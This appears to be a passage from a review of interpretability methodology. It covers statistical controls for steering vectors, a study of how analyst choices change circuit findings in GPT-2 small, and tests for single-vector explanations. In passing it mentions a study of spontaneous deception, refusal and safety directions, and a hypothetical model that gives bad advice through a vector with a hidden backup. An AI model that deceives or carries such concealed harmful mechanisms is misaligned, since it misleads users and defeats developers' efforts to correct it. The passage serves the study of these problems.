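| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on the sample | A vector changes when the researchers use different prompts |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | One direction cannot represent the days of the week in order |
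| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Several directions control refusal |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measurement concerns something other than the claim | A probe reads a concept that the model does not use |

More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, and control experiments can expose many mismatches. These methods do not solve non-identifiability, where rival explanations fit the same evidence equally well. Solving it requires either a narrower class of explanations or interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results.

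The basic control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism, such as one with random weights. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained model. Twenty random versions are enough for a simple significance test. If the real result beats all B random ones, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.048 for B = 20. The study of spontaneous deception used six random directions, so a p-value from this test could not fall below 1/7, or 0.14.

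Shuffled labels are a better control for steering than a language model with random weights, which writes gibberish with or without the vector. Researchers could randomly reassign the "harmful" and "harmless" labels among the prompts, compute a difference in means, and scale the result to the length of the real vector.

### How much depends on the analyst?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to complete sentences about two people. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a component, how to score the output and how well a circuit must perform to count. Every option came from a published implementation.

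Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the computation was spread. The statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs of combinations. The most common statement, accounting for 41 per cent, described a widely spread computation mainly in early layers. The next most common, at 28 per cent, described a compact computation mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

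Using the same random sample of prompts throughout reduced the disagreement only from 73.2 to 73.1 per cent. Repeating an analysis on fresh prompts, a common check, would therefore have revealed almost none of this disagreement. Standardising the score, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

Random circuits at first appeared more consistent than the real ones, with 67.7 per cent disagreement. This was an artefact of size, because a large random circuit touches every component and so always yields the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed in 27.5 per cent of pairs and the random ones in 42.3 per cent, so the real circuits do contain information that the comparison with unmatched sizes had hidden.

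The study covers one model and one task, and it gives every published option equal weight, though some may be better than others. More than half of the usable circuits also came from one of the four scoring methods. Still, steering involves similar choices, and ablating differently estimated safety directions in Gemma showed that those choices can matter as much.

### What a test of a single-vector explanation needs

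To show that a behaviour arises through movement along one vector, a good test would include:

- Controls of the same length as the vector. These should include at least 20 random directions, some directions from shuffled labels, and a direction for another real concept, since random directions alone are easy to beat.
- Behaviours that played no part in choosing the vector. Researchers should state in advance which of these the vector will change and which it will leave alone.
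- Removal as well as addition, at the same layers. Resetting the component to its ordinary value is safer than setting it to zero. If the claim concerns training, researchers should also remove the vector during training, since Nadaf's persona directions mattered much more then than afterwards.
- A measurement of how far the model moves along the vector by itself. The function vectors that worked only when they were far longer than the normal shift would fail this test.
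- At least one rival explanation, and a case in which the two predict different results, such as Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request was harmful.
- Side effects on fluency, on unrelated abilities and on the narrow task that the model was trained to do.
- Results across a range of layers, strengths and extraction methods, including those that did not work.

### Does it matter if several explanations work?

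Several different vectors could pass all these tests. Some researchers do not see this as a problem. When critics objected that swapping activations can work through pathways that are normally inactive, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues also point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

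If two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every input, every intervention and every further round of training, choosing between them would be a matter of convenience. Usually, researchers know only that the explanations agree on the tests run so far. Suppose a model gives bad advice after training. One explanation is that training added a vector v, and another is that it added v and a backup w, either of which is enough to cause the bad advice. Both predict that adding v to the original model will produce bad advice, but only the second predicts that the trained model will still give bad advice after v is removed. A developer trying to fix the model therefore needs to know which explanation is right.

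*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one. The evidence then supports whatever those explanations have in common. If ten dissimilar vectors at layer 22 all make a model describe itself as a risk-taker, researchers can conclude that a change at that layer is enough to produce the description, but not that any one of the ten is the model's representation of risk.
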